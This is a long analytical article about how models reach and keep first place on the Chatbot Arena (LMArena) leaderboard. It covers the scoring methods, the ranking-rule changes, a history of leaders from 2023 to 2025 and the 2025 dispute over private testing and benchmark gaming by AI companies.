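# How long AI models stay first on the Chatbot Arena (LMArena) leaderboard

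## How the Arena ranks models and what counts as first place

The Arena is a public website that ranks AI chat models by popular vote. Visitors type a question, read two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and pick the one they prefer. The site turns those choices into a score for each model and publishes the scores as a leaderboard. The research organisation LMSYS opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. The project later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026.

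The first leaderboard, published in LMSYS's launch post *Chatbot Arena* (3 May 2023), ranked nine models using 4,700 votes. By June 2026, the company that runs the Arena counted more than 82 million votes. It now has separate boards for images, video, search and coding, but "first on the Arena" usually means first on the overall text board. How long a model stays first depends on its rivals and on how the company calculates the rankings. The company has more than once changed both how it computes scores and how it turns them into ranks.

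### From votes to scores

Each comparison is called a battle. The visitor can keep chatting with both models before voting, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The visitor does not choose the two models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampling rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most.

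LMSYS counted only votes cast while the models' names were still hidden, and later filters exclude more votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the July 2025 pipeline dropped about 10% of votes because they came from heavily repeated prompts, and just under 4% because the user had tried to make a model reveal its identity, for instance by asking its name.

To turn votes into scores LMSYS began with Elo, the rating system of competitive chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts the result. If model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, then

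P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a lead of 4 points, the exponent is −0.01 and the probability is 50.6%, so the leader should win about 506 of 1,000 battles against the runner-up, counting each tie as half a win. The probability rises to 55.7% for a lead of 40 points and 64% for 100 points. Leads at the top are often only a few points. On the three boards discussed below, they were 5, 2 and 4 points.

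Elo updates both models' ratings after every battle. Each new rating is the old rating plus K times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted one. The Arena's code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, sets K at 4, so when two equally rated models meet, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. Elo gives recent battles more weight than old ones, which suits a chess player who improves with practice but mostly adds noise for a model that never changes. LMSYS did see the ratings fluctuate. It first tried shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and pooling the results, which steadied the ratings but produced error ranges that were too wide.

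On 7 December 2023, a second post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), announced a lasting fix, a move to the Bradley–Terry model. The formula for the win probability stays the same, but instead of adjusting scores after each battle, the new method finds the scores that make the whole voting record most probable. The order of the battles therefore no longer matters. LMSYS gave two reasons for the switch. It had the complete history of every battle, unlike chess federations, which work with scattered clubs, and most models don't change after release. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains more generally that an online score, updated after each battle, adapts when the data shift but never settles, while a batch score, fitted to all the battles at once, settles on the true value if there is one.

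The switch probably changed few models' ranks, since LMSYS found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost identical rankings. It did improve the estimate of uncertainty. Chiang and colleagues write the same rating model with natural exponentials, so multiplying their coefficients by 400/ln 10, about 174, converts them to the leaderboard's chess-style scale.

Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 100 points to every model would leave every prediction unchanged. The scale also drifts over time. The March 2023 release of GPT-4, a frozen version, scored 1201 in LMSYS's post of December 2023. In February 2026 it scored 1287, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026). A record high score by itself is therefore weak evidence of anything.

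### From scores to ranks

Every Arena score has a confidence interval, a range around the score that reflects sampling error. LMArena's published ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, computes a 95% interval in its standard example. The interval narrows as a model receives more votes. On the February 2026 leaderboard, a new model with 3,679 votes had a margin of ±10 points, while an established model with 35,513 votes had a margin of ±4.

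For years the Arena used these intervals to assign ranks. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models that are statistically better, meaning models whose whole interval lies above its own. Models could therefore share a rank. The rule is designed to make it unlikely that any model is ranked lower than it deserves, but it gives no similar guarantee against ranking a model too high.

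The top of the text board in mid-October 2025, as preserved in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, shows how this worked in practice.

| Model | Company | Arena score | Votes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | Google | 1451 | 54,137 | 1 |
| claude-opus-4-1 (thinking) | Anthropic | 1446 | 21,340 | 1 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 (thinking) | Anthropic | 1445 | 6,312 | 1 |
| gpt-4.5-preview | OpenAI | 1441 | 14,644 | 1 |
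| chatgpt-4o-latest | OpenAI | 1440 | 40,052 | 2 |

Four models from three companies shared first place. The fifth model, chatgpt-4o-latest, scored one point below gpt-4.5-preview, which was among the four. A one-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.1% for the higher model, and the two ranked differently mainly because of their vote counts. With 14,644 votes, gpt-4.5-preview had a confidence interval wide enough to overlap with that of gemini-2.5-pro. chatgpt-4o-latest had almost three times as many votes, and its narrower interval did not overlap. Under this rule, a model could lose its share of first place simply because more people had voted on it.

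The company dropped the rule on 14 November 2025. The new method, as Arena announced it, gives each model a "raw rank", which is its position by score alone with no ties, and a "rank spread", which is the range from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose interval lies wholly above the model's own, which is how the old rank was calculated. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper end exceeds the model's lower end.

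As of 11 February 2026, Cherry AI's copy of the leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning ("thinking") first at 1505 and plain Claude Opus 4.6 second at 1503, each with a rank spread of 1 to 2. Under the old rule, both would have been first. Google's gemini-3-pro, at 1486, had a spread of 3 to 3, so first place was outside its range.

Seven weeks later, on 29 March, the number of models whose best possible rank was 1 had risen to four, according to Cherry AI's *モデルランキング* (2026), the Japanese edition of the same page: the two Claude entries at 1504 and 1500, Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview at 1493 and xAI's grok-4.20-beta1 at 1491. The old board would have shown a four-way tie among three companies, much as in October, but the new one listed only one model in first place.

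The announcement counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser test than overlapping confidence intervals. On the March board, the leader's confidence interval was 1498 to 1510 and gemini-3-pro's was 1482 to 1490, so the leader was clearly ahead. But their rank spreads were 1 to 4 and 3 to 8, which overlap, so the announcement's definition counts them as tied. Overlapping confidence intervals are a safer definition of "statistical tie".

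### How the leader can change while the models stay the same

A rule change like the one in November 2025 immediately removes a tie without altering any score, but other revisions have changed the scores themselves.

Style control, which LMSYS (2024) introduced on 28 August 2024, is the adjustment with the largest visible effect on the order. Voters tend to like long answers with headings, bold type and bulleted lists, and a model can pick up wins that way without being more correct. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) explains that style control adds terms to the regression that produces the scores, for differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold passages and lists. Each style feature gets its own coefficient, as if it were a competitor. The model's score then excludes whatever part of its success the style terms can account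 for.

The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore matters little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but much more between answers of 20 and 40. Suppose a leader wins 55.7% of its battles with the runner-up, a 40-point lead, but writes much longer answers. If length alone is worth 40 points in those battles, style control removes the lead.

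Adjusting for length and formatting changed the rankings. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the strongest models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On the subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with chatgpt-4o-latest for first place. Length mattered far more than formatting. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, so neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted ranking is clearly the correct one. An answer that reasons step by step may be both longer and better, for example, and the adjustment could then remove some credit for quality along with the credit for length.

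For a while, the Arena published ranks both with and without style control. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the leaderboard from 25 June 2025, lists both ranks for each model. The same two Google models come first and second either way, but style control moves a DeepSeek model from third to sixth and an xAI model from third to seventh.

Style control had become the default by late August 2025. On 26 August, LMArena announced in its changelog that the search board would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores because style works differently there, which implies that style-controlled scores were already the default elsewhere. Style control is also the "default" in the rules of a betting market for the end of September, in Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?*. The changelog begins on 14 July 2025 and has no entry for the switch, so the switch may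 well have happened before then. A list of leaders from before and after mid-2025 therefore combines two different measurements.

On 23 July 2025 the company made two further changes. It began to compute confidence intervals with a closed formula instead of resampling the votes. The two methods agreed closely, so this alone should have altered very little. It also improved how it weights battles. New models have few battles and retired ones can gain no more, so the fit now gives each battle a weight inversely proportional to how often such battles appear. These weights would make no systematic difference to the scores if the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, but it does not. A model may do better against some opponents than its score predicts, and its score falls when those battles count for less. A model with a narrow lead can lose first place this way. An increase in ties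 was more predictable, because reweighting increases the variance of the scores, and Arena said the wider intervals would bring more shared ranks. The four-way tie in October occurred under this method.

A change on 12 May 2026 had the opposite effect. In direct chat, a visitor talks to one model of their choice. Since March 2026, the site had been turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. It began counting votes from these battles on 12 May, and the votes collected since March were to be added over the next month. More votes narrow the intervals and so reduce ties. But the new battles also begin mid-conversation and more often involve longer and harder prompts, coding, and requests with precise instructions. A model that excels at these therefore rises relative to others even if the model itself hasn't changed.

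The new votes had two biases. Voters in these sessions favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an edge if its own company had produced the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a correction term for each bias to the fit, as it does for style control. It told users to expect slight shifts in score, which can change first place when the lead is two points.

### What a tenure measures

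Tenure is the unbroken time that someone holds first place, and the definition leaves two choices open.

A strict count gives first place only to the model with the highest score. This produces a single leader unless there is an exact draw, but a lead due only to noise can start or end a tenure. A lenient count includes every model statistically tied for first. On the October 2025 board, the strict count makes gemini-2.5-pro the only leader, while the lenient count adds three more models, including gpt-4.5-preview, which trailed by ten points. Tenures under the lenient count are longer and overlap, so their lengths can add up to more than the calendar time they cover.

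The other choice is whether to credit first place to a version, a family or a company. LMSYS pooled all votes for GPT-4 until December 2023, although OpenAI had replaced the March release with the June one on 27 June. When LMSYS separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. The first GPT-4's own run has to end in the summer of 2023, when LMSYS withdrew it, although the GPT-4 family's run continues until March 2024. Similarly, if plain Claude Opus 4.6 had gained three points on the thinking version in February 2026, a different board entry would have taken first place, but the leading family and company would have stayed the same.

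Prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, have written rules for deciding which model is first. Kalshi, a US exchange, first compares the models' Arena ranks, which can be shared. It breaks ties by higher Arena score, then by more votes, then by earlier release. Under these rules, gemini-2.5-pro would win the October tie on its Arena score. Robinhood's *Top AI this week* used the same sequence for a contract on 23 May 2026, half a year after the Arena had stopped sharing ranks. In Robinhood's earlier *Best AI at the end of 2025* contract, a tie for first meant that every outcome resolved to "No", so nobody who had backed a leader would have been paid after a tie like October's.

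Both Robinhood contracts use the leaderboard with style control removed, which is no longer the version visitors see first. Most of the money traded on the leaderboard at Polymarket, a rival exchange, in June 2026 also depended on that version. According to Struct, about $5 million was traded on which company would lead on 30 June without style control, compared with roughly $1 million on the same question with style control. A different company could have won each market.

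Other contracts use the remaining definitions. In Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, a tie for the top score counts as first place. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* uses individual leaderboard entries and breaks exact ties alphabetically, which would put claude-opus-4-6 ahead of claude-opus-4-6-thinking because its name is shorter.

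## From GPT-4's long lead to monthly changes, May 2023 to March 2025

The Arena's first leader was Vicuna-13B, a small open model. LMSYS had built it itself by training Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared. On the leaderboard of 3 May 2023, Vicuna-13B scored 1169, 87 points ahead of Koala-13B from Berkeley. The board did not yet include any of the large commercial models.

Vicuna's lead lasted a week. On 10 May, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added three commercial models, and OpenAI's GPT-4 entered in first place with a rating of 1274. Anthropic's Claude-v1 came second at 1224. Vicuna dropped to fourth at 1083, although the model had not changed. GPT-4's lead over Claude was less secure than the 50-point gap suggested. A gap that size predicts that the leader wins 57% of battles, but GPT-4 won only 34 of their 66 battles that did not end in a tie,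 or 52%. With so few battles, the difference could easily be chance.

GPT-4's score had fallen to 1225 by late May, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023). It was 1206 in a copy of the 2 August leaderboard on Hugging Face (2023), still 40 points ahead of Claude-1. Ars Technica reported that a version of GPT-4 stayed first from about 10 May 2023 until 26 March 2024. That is about 321 days.

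### Several versions shared the lead

The original version, GPT-4-0314, held first place for only 48 days of that run, until GPT-4-0613 replaced it on 27 June. OpenAI launched the first GPT-4 Turbo preview, GPT-4-1106-preview, on 6 November, and by 7 December LMSYS ranked it first, with a rating of 1217 from 7,007 votes. It overtook the June version sometime between those dates, so the June version led for 132 to 163 days.

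The Turbo preview then led for 110 to 141 days until Claude 3 Opus passed it, or for less time if OpenAI's January update, GPT-4-0125-preview, was ahead for part of that period. No single version led for much more than five months, about half of the GPT-4 family's time in first place.

Even that may overstate how well the June version did, because the pooled GPT-4 entry still included votes for the March version through the autumn. LMSYS offered three possible explanations for the March version's 49-point advantage once the two were listed separately: the Arena's users might have changed over the summer, the retired March version had never been compared with the newer models, or people really did prefer it.

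LMSYS put the March version back into battles to find out. By late March 2024 it had 33,499 votes and led the June version by 27 points, 1185 to 1158. The preference was apparently real, but about half as large as it first looked. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who had studied changes in OpenAI's models, told CIO Dive that the March version did better than later versions on some tasks. The June version was by then only 12 points above Claude-1. With the two versions scored separately, GPT-4's lead in the autumn of 2023 might have been very narrow.

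### Why the lead lasted so long

GPT-4 was more than a year old when it lost first place. Independent AI researcher Simon Willison thought OpenAI's rivals had simply been slow, writing in *The king is dead* that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up" (Willison, 2024). The scores support this, particularly for Anthropic, whose newer models scored lower with voters than its first. In August 2023 Claude-2 scored 1135 against Claude-1's 1166, and in December Claude-2.1 scored 1118. Google's most capable model, Gemini Ultra, was not on the leaderboard when GPT-4's lead ended.

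GPT-4 was also more capable than its competitors. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) compared models on MT-Bench, a set of test questions with follow-ups, and found GPT-4 clearly better than Claude and GPT-3.5 at coding and reasoning.

Users were more puzzled by GPT-4 Turbo, which scored far above everything else even though many found it lazier and worse at following instructions than the GPT-4 it replaced. One explanation came up in *How does GPT-4 Turbo do so well?*, a discussion started by endolith. People rarely bring long, difficult tasks to the Arena, since they may well get two bad answers, and long conversations are awkward to hold with two models at once. Turbo might therefore have been better at the short questions that voters asked and worse at the longer work that subscribers did. A participant confirmed that the vast majority of Arena conversations had only one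 turn, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that Turbo was worse in longer conversations.

OpenAI's updates did much to extend GPT-4's lead. By March 2024, Google's Gemini Pro (1203) and Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet (1198) had both passed the original GPT-4. Without Turbo, the GPT-4 family would have lost first place to weaker models than the one that eventually took it.

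### Claude 3 Opus takes first place by two points

Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* preserves the top of the board from 26 March 2024:

| Model | Company | Arena score | Votes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1253 | 33,250 | 1 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | OpenAI | 1251 | 54,141 | 1 |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | OpenAI | 1248 | 34,825 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro | Google | 1203 | 12,476 | 4 |

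A two-point lead means an expected win rate of 50.3%. GPT-4 no longer had the highest score, but the ranking rule of the time placed all three models joint first. Headlines about GPT-4 falling to second were right only if models were ranked by score alone.

The difference greatly affects GPT-4's tenure. An updated GPT-4 Turbo regained the highest score on 11 April, after 16 days. If the statistical tie held during those 16 days, a lenient count gives the GPT-4 family an unbroken run of about a year, from May 2023 until at least the arrival of GPT-4o in May 2024.

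### The leaders up to March 2025

The table below uses the strict count where the scores allow it and notes ties where they don't. A dash marks a missing figure.

| First from | Model | Company | Score | Gap to second | Days held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | 1169 | 87 | 7 |
| 10 May 2023 | GPT-4, several versions | OpenAI | 1274 | 50 | 321 |
| 26 March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1253 | 2 | 16 |
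| 11 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April) | OpenAI | – | – | about 32 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | – | – | about 80 |
| 1 August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro experimental | Google | 1300 | 14 | 13 |
| 14 August 2024 | ChatGPT-4o-latest (August) | OpenAI | 1314 | 17 | about a month |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | – | – | at most 63 |
| By 14 November 2024 | ChatGPT-4o-latest (September) | OpenAI | – | – | – |
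| 14 November 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1114 | Google | 1344 | tie | 7 |
| 21 November 2024 | ChatGPT-4o-latest (November) | OpenAI | – | – | about 1 alone |
| 21 November 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1121 | Google | – | tie | about 15, shared |
| 6 December 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1206 | Google | – | – | about 46 |
| 21 January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | – | – | about 27 |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 (early version) | xAI | 1402 | – | about 14 |
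| 3 March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | – | – | about 3 weeks |

Most of these dates are those of public announcements and could be off by several days. The leaderboard changed only when Arena updated it. *chatbot-arena-elo* (mathewhe, 2025), a dataset that copies the leaderboard, lists updates on 30 December 2024 and on 6, 16, 24 and 28 January 2025, 4 to 10 days apart. Arena has since released the full history of its published leaderboards, which would allow an exact count.

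### April to August 2024

The April version of GPT-4 Turbo took first place after more than 8,000 votes, according to an LMSYS post quoted in Hi-Network's *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the best AI model crown from Anthropic's Claude 3* (2024). It led the overall, coding and English rankings. ZDNET's *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the 'best AI model' crown from Anthropic's Claude 3* (2024) listed Claude 3 Opus second and the November Turbo preview third. GPT-4o followed a month later. It entered in first place, and OpenAI then held four of the top six places, according to Synthedia's *Accolades for OpenAI's GPT-4o Are Rising*.

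GPT-4o could enter at the top because it had already been in battles under aliases such as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". The August ChatGPT update also collected over 11,000 votes as "anonymous-chatbot" in the week before OpenAI announced it. Claude 3 Opus, by contrast, climbed the board in public for about three weeks after its release. Private testing removes that delay, so the leader can lose first place on the day a rival launches.

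Google first led on 1 August 2024, when an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1300. OODA Loop's *Google Gemini 1.5 Pro leaps ahead in AI race, challenging GPT-4o* lists GPT-4o at 1286 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1271. Google mentioned its Arena lead at its product launch on 13 August and lost the lead the next day, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported. Some later blogs wrongly say that Google first led in 2025.

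Claude 3.5 Sonnet was third on the overall text board in early August 2024, 29 points behind Gemini. In mid-November, OpenAI and Google held all of the top five places, according to Tom's Guide's *Google drops new Gemini model and it goes straight to the top* (2024). Undated blogs also claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for six months, which may come from other leaderboards. In December 2024, the October edition of the model led the Arena's separate web development board by 196 points, according to Willison's *12 posts tagged "lm-arena"* (2025). A lead of that size means winning about three-quarters of battles with the runner-up.

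### The autumn of 2024

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, took first place in September. The Decoder, an AI news site, warned that the small number of votes, just over 6,000 for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini combined, could skew the result. By mid-November, o1-preview had fallen behind the September version of ChatGPT-4o-latest, an older model. A score based on a few thousand votes can easily change as more come in, so the order could have changed without a new release.

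o1-preview stayed first for longer on the style-controlled ranking than on the ordinary one. According to Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model*, it still led the style-controlled ranking on 14 November, when Gemini-Exp-1114 and ChatGPT-4o-latest shared first place on the ordinary one. Gemini's win rate against ChatGPT-4o-latest was exactly 50%.

The fastest changes came a week later. OpenAI's November update to ChatGPT-4o-latest took first place on 21 November, according to Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024). Google responded with Gemini-Exp-1121 within about a day, according to What's brewing in AI's *OpenAI and Google playing leapfrog*. The Arena described the two models as tied in a post quoted in TestingCatalog's *Google AI Studio unveils experimental model now ranked 1 on LMArena* (2024). Willison and Neowin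 disagree about which was ahead. Willison put the new Gemini first on 22 November, while Neowin treated ChatGPT-4o-latest as the model to beat on 6 December, the day Gemini-Exp-1206 passed them both.

### Frequent updates shorten a version's tenure

ChatGPT-4o-latest is the name developers use to reach whatever model currently runs in ChatGPT, and OpenAI changes that model without warning. The Arena listed the August, September and November versions separately, so when OpenAI replaces a leading version with a better one, the old version's tenure ends even though the same product is still first.

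OpenAI led for 92 days, from 14 August to 14 November 2024, but no single version of ChatGPT-4o-latest or o1-preview stayed first that long. Earlier that year it had led for 112 days with GPT-4 Turbo and then GPT-4o. Similarly, three of Google's experimental models reached first place in the 22 days from 14 November to 6 December. The table lists 14 leaders from Claude 3 Opus onward, a little more than one a month, but first place changed companies only eight times after Opus took it.

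Interconnects' *Artifacts Log 4* (2024), commenting on the leaders from May to September 2024, credited OpenAI's gains to style and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Arena voters express similar preferences, and a company can repeat this training without building a new model from scratch. *Artifacts Log 4* described o1-preview's success as more surprising because its answers read so differently from those of the other leaders.

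Google kept first place into 2025. On 21 January its reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed its earlier leader, Gemini-Exp-1206, which extended the company's run to about 73 days. xAI ended that run on 17 February with an early version of Grok 3, the first model to score above 1400. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took over on 3 March and led until Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived later that month. Willison noted that by 27 March another version of ChatGPT-4o-latest had entered the leaderboard in second place, behind the new Gemini.

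## The 2025 dispute over private testing and the reliability of the rankings

Private testing had let GPT-4o and other models enter the leaderboard in first place. It became controversial in April 2025, when Meta advertised the Arena score of a model that the public could not use. Later that month, researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities argued that private testing and other Arena practices favoured the largest companies. LMArena rejected most of their argument but changed some of its rules.

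### Meta's experimental Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. It reported an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that, according to the small print, the model on the Arena was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

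LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control on, the experimental model dropped from second place to fifth. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Score differences between models were often marginal, so the 30-place gap between the two versions may exaggerate their difference in quality.

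Meta had not broken any explicit rule. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that Meta had customised the model to appeal to voters, and LMArena promised to update its policies. Under the rules in LMArena's introduction to the platform, only publicly released models with longer-term support can receive a rank, and the experimental Maverick met neither condition.

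Maverick came second, so the episode did not affect which model led or how long any model stayed first. With a somewhat higher score, a model nobody could use would have taken first place and cut short the previous leader's stay. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because the model was unavailable.

### Private variants and unpublished scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they had a stake in the outcome. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals.

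The Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles themselves between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants on the main board to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the vision board. These counts depend on the models identifying their makers correctly, and the researchers could not attribute 14 other models to any company. Still, private testing was certainly common, since LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests by the Arena's second anniversary, alongside more than 400 public models.

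Under a policy LMSYS published in March 2024, companies received the results of private tests confidentially, so they could test many variants and release the highest-scoring one without publishing the other scores. Singh and colleagues argued that this inflates the published scores and helps explain why the top-ranked model changed so quickly. Google took the lead on 14 November 2024 and retook it with another model a week later. They thought this unlikely unless Google had been testing several variants at once.

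The researchers are probably right about the parallel tests. But fast changes at the top are not evidence of inflated scores, because a company with several finished models can respond quickly to a rival even if every score is accurate. The companies with the most private variants also did not always lead. Meta had by far the most and did not reach first place. OpenAI and xAI both led during the months the researchers monitored, although the researchers found only two private variants from OpenAI and one from xAI on the main board.

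### How much a company gains by choosing the best score

A variant's measured score is its true strength plus sampling error, so the highest of several scores is probably inflated by luck. If the variants are equally strong, their scores differ only by luck, and the effect on the highest score is easy to calculate.

New models typically have a 95% confidence interval of ±10 points, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring of ten equally strong variants would on average score 1.54 standard errors, or about 8 points, too high.

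| Equally strong variants tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 |

Eight points is a small difference in quality, raising the expected win rate from 50% to 51.2%. But leads at the top are often even smaller, so luck alone can easily decide which model is first.

LMArena came to a similar figure in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case, partly because it uses an approximation, σ√(2 ln N), that is too high for small numbers of variants. Replacing √(2 ln N) with the exact factor of 2.25, and keeping the appendix's standard error of 6.34, gives a gain of about 14 points.

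In the simulation in the paper's main text, choosing the best of 10 variants raised the top score by about 100 points. This gain is far larger because Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing strength, drawing each one's true score from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200. A gain of 100 points from ten draws implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is 13 times the sampling error in the calculation above. The appendix to the May 2025 revision reports a smaller gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points.

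LMArena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result was "entirely driven by the choice of V", the variance. This is correct, and the researchers did not estimate the variance from Arena data. But LMArena's alternative, in which all variants are identical, isn't realistic either, because companies test variants they have trained differently.

The appendix also considers a standard deviation of 20 points between variants. With ten variants and a standard error of 5, the best variant would score about 32 points above the average. About 2 of those points would come from luck, and the other 30 from picking a variant that voters really prefer.

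LMArena was therefore largely right that a big gain has to come from a better model, if "better" means more popular with Arena voters. It also considers private testing beneficial because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues' objection still holds for a company that submits only one model, because it may lose to a rival that could choose among ten, even if the rival's models are weaker on average.

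A gain from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the published score combines equal numbers of votes from before and after the release, an excess of 8 points falls to 4. A model that reaches first place by luck could therefore end the previous leader's run and then lose the position within weeks, even without a new release. A real difference between variants doesn't shrink, so choosing the better variant can also lengthen a company's time in first place.

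### The test with identical models

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the Arena itself. In March 2025, they submitted the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different aliases, without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

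LMArena replied that the paper had left out the confidence intervals. For the identical copies, the intervals were roughly ±27 and ±20 points and overlapped heavily. The 17-point gap is about one standard error of the difference, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

The two sides don't really disagree about this result. LMArena showed that the scores were consistent with two equally strong models, and Singh and colleagues showed that a company could still publish only the higher score. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to attribute to chance. If their intervals were about as wide, the gap is a little over two standard errors, so some of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

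### Unequal sampling

The Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, against 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. These are peak rates from small daily samples. OpenAI's figure, for example, comes from GPT-4.5 appearing in 34 of the 100 battles the researchers collected on 28 February 2025, just after its release.

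LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, because this gives visitors a better experience. Its policy also favours new models, which need votes quickly. Singh and colleagues disagreed with this policy and wanted LMArena to return to Chiang and colleagues' rule, which favours pairs of models whose results are most uncertain.

Extra battles narrow a model's confidence interval without raising its expected score, so unequal sampling could change which models shared first place under the ranking rule of the time. Extra battles also get a new model onto the leaderboard sooner, which can shorten the previous leader's time in first place by some days. Sampling strong models more often helps identify the leader, because it collects more votes where the gaps between scores are smallest, but it leaves the scores of weaker and less well-known models less certain.

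### Access to prompts and votes

Companies also get data from the battles. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt the Arena sends it, while others can ask for up to 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. A company can get more data by testing more variants. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

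These prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the advantage, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were slightly lower with Arena data, so the improvement seems specific to Arena-style questions.

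LMArena answered that the 112% figure doesn't apply to the Arena because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. This objection is fair, because although rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on the Arena, a gain on one doesn't guarantee an equal gain on the other. Still, the experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data helps to some degree. If so, the data could affect both which company is first and how long it stays there, because the company with the most battles keeps receiving the most new data.

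LMArena also disputed the share of open models. It said the paper gave open-source models a share of 8.8%, while its own official statistics showed 40.9% for open models. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The paper gives 8.9% for models under fully open licences and another 29.7% for open-weight models, such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions. The two categories total 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

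### Unannounced removals

According to Singh and colleagues, 205 of the 243 public models had nearly disappeared from battles by spring 2025, averaging ten or fewer over seven weeks. The Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open ones.

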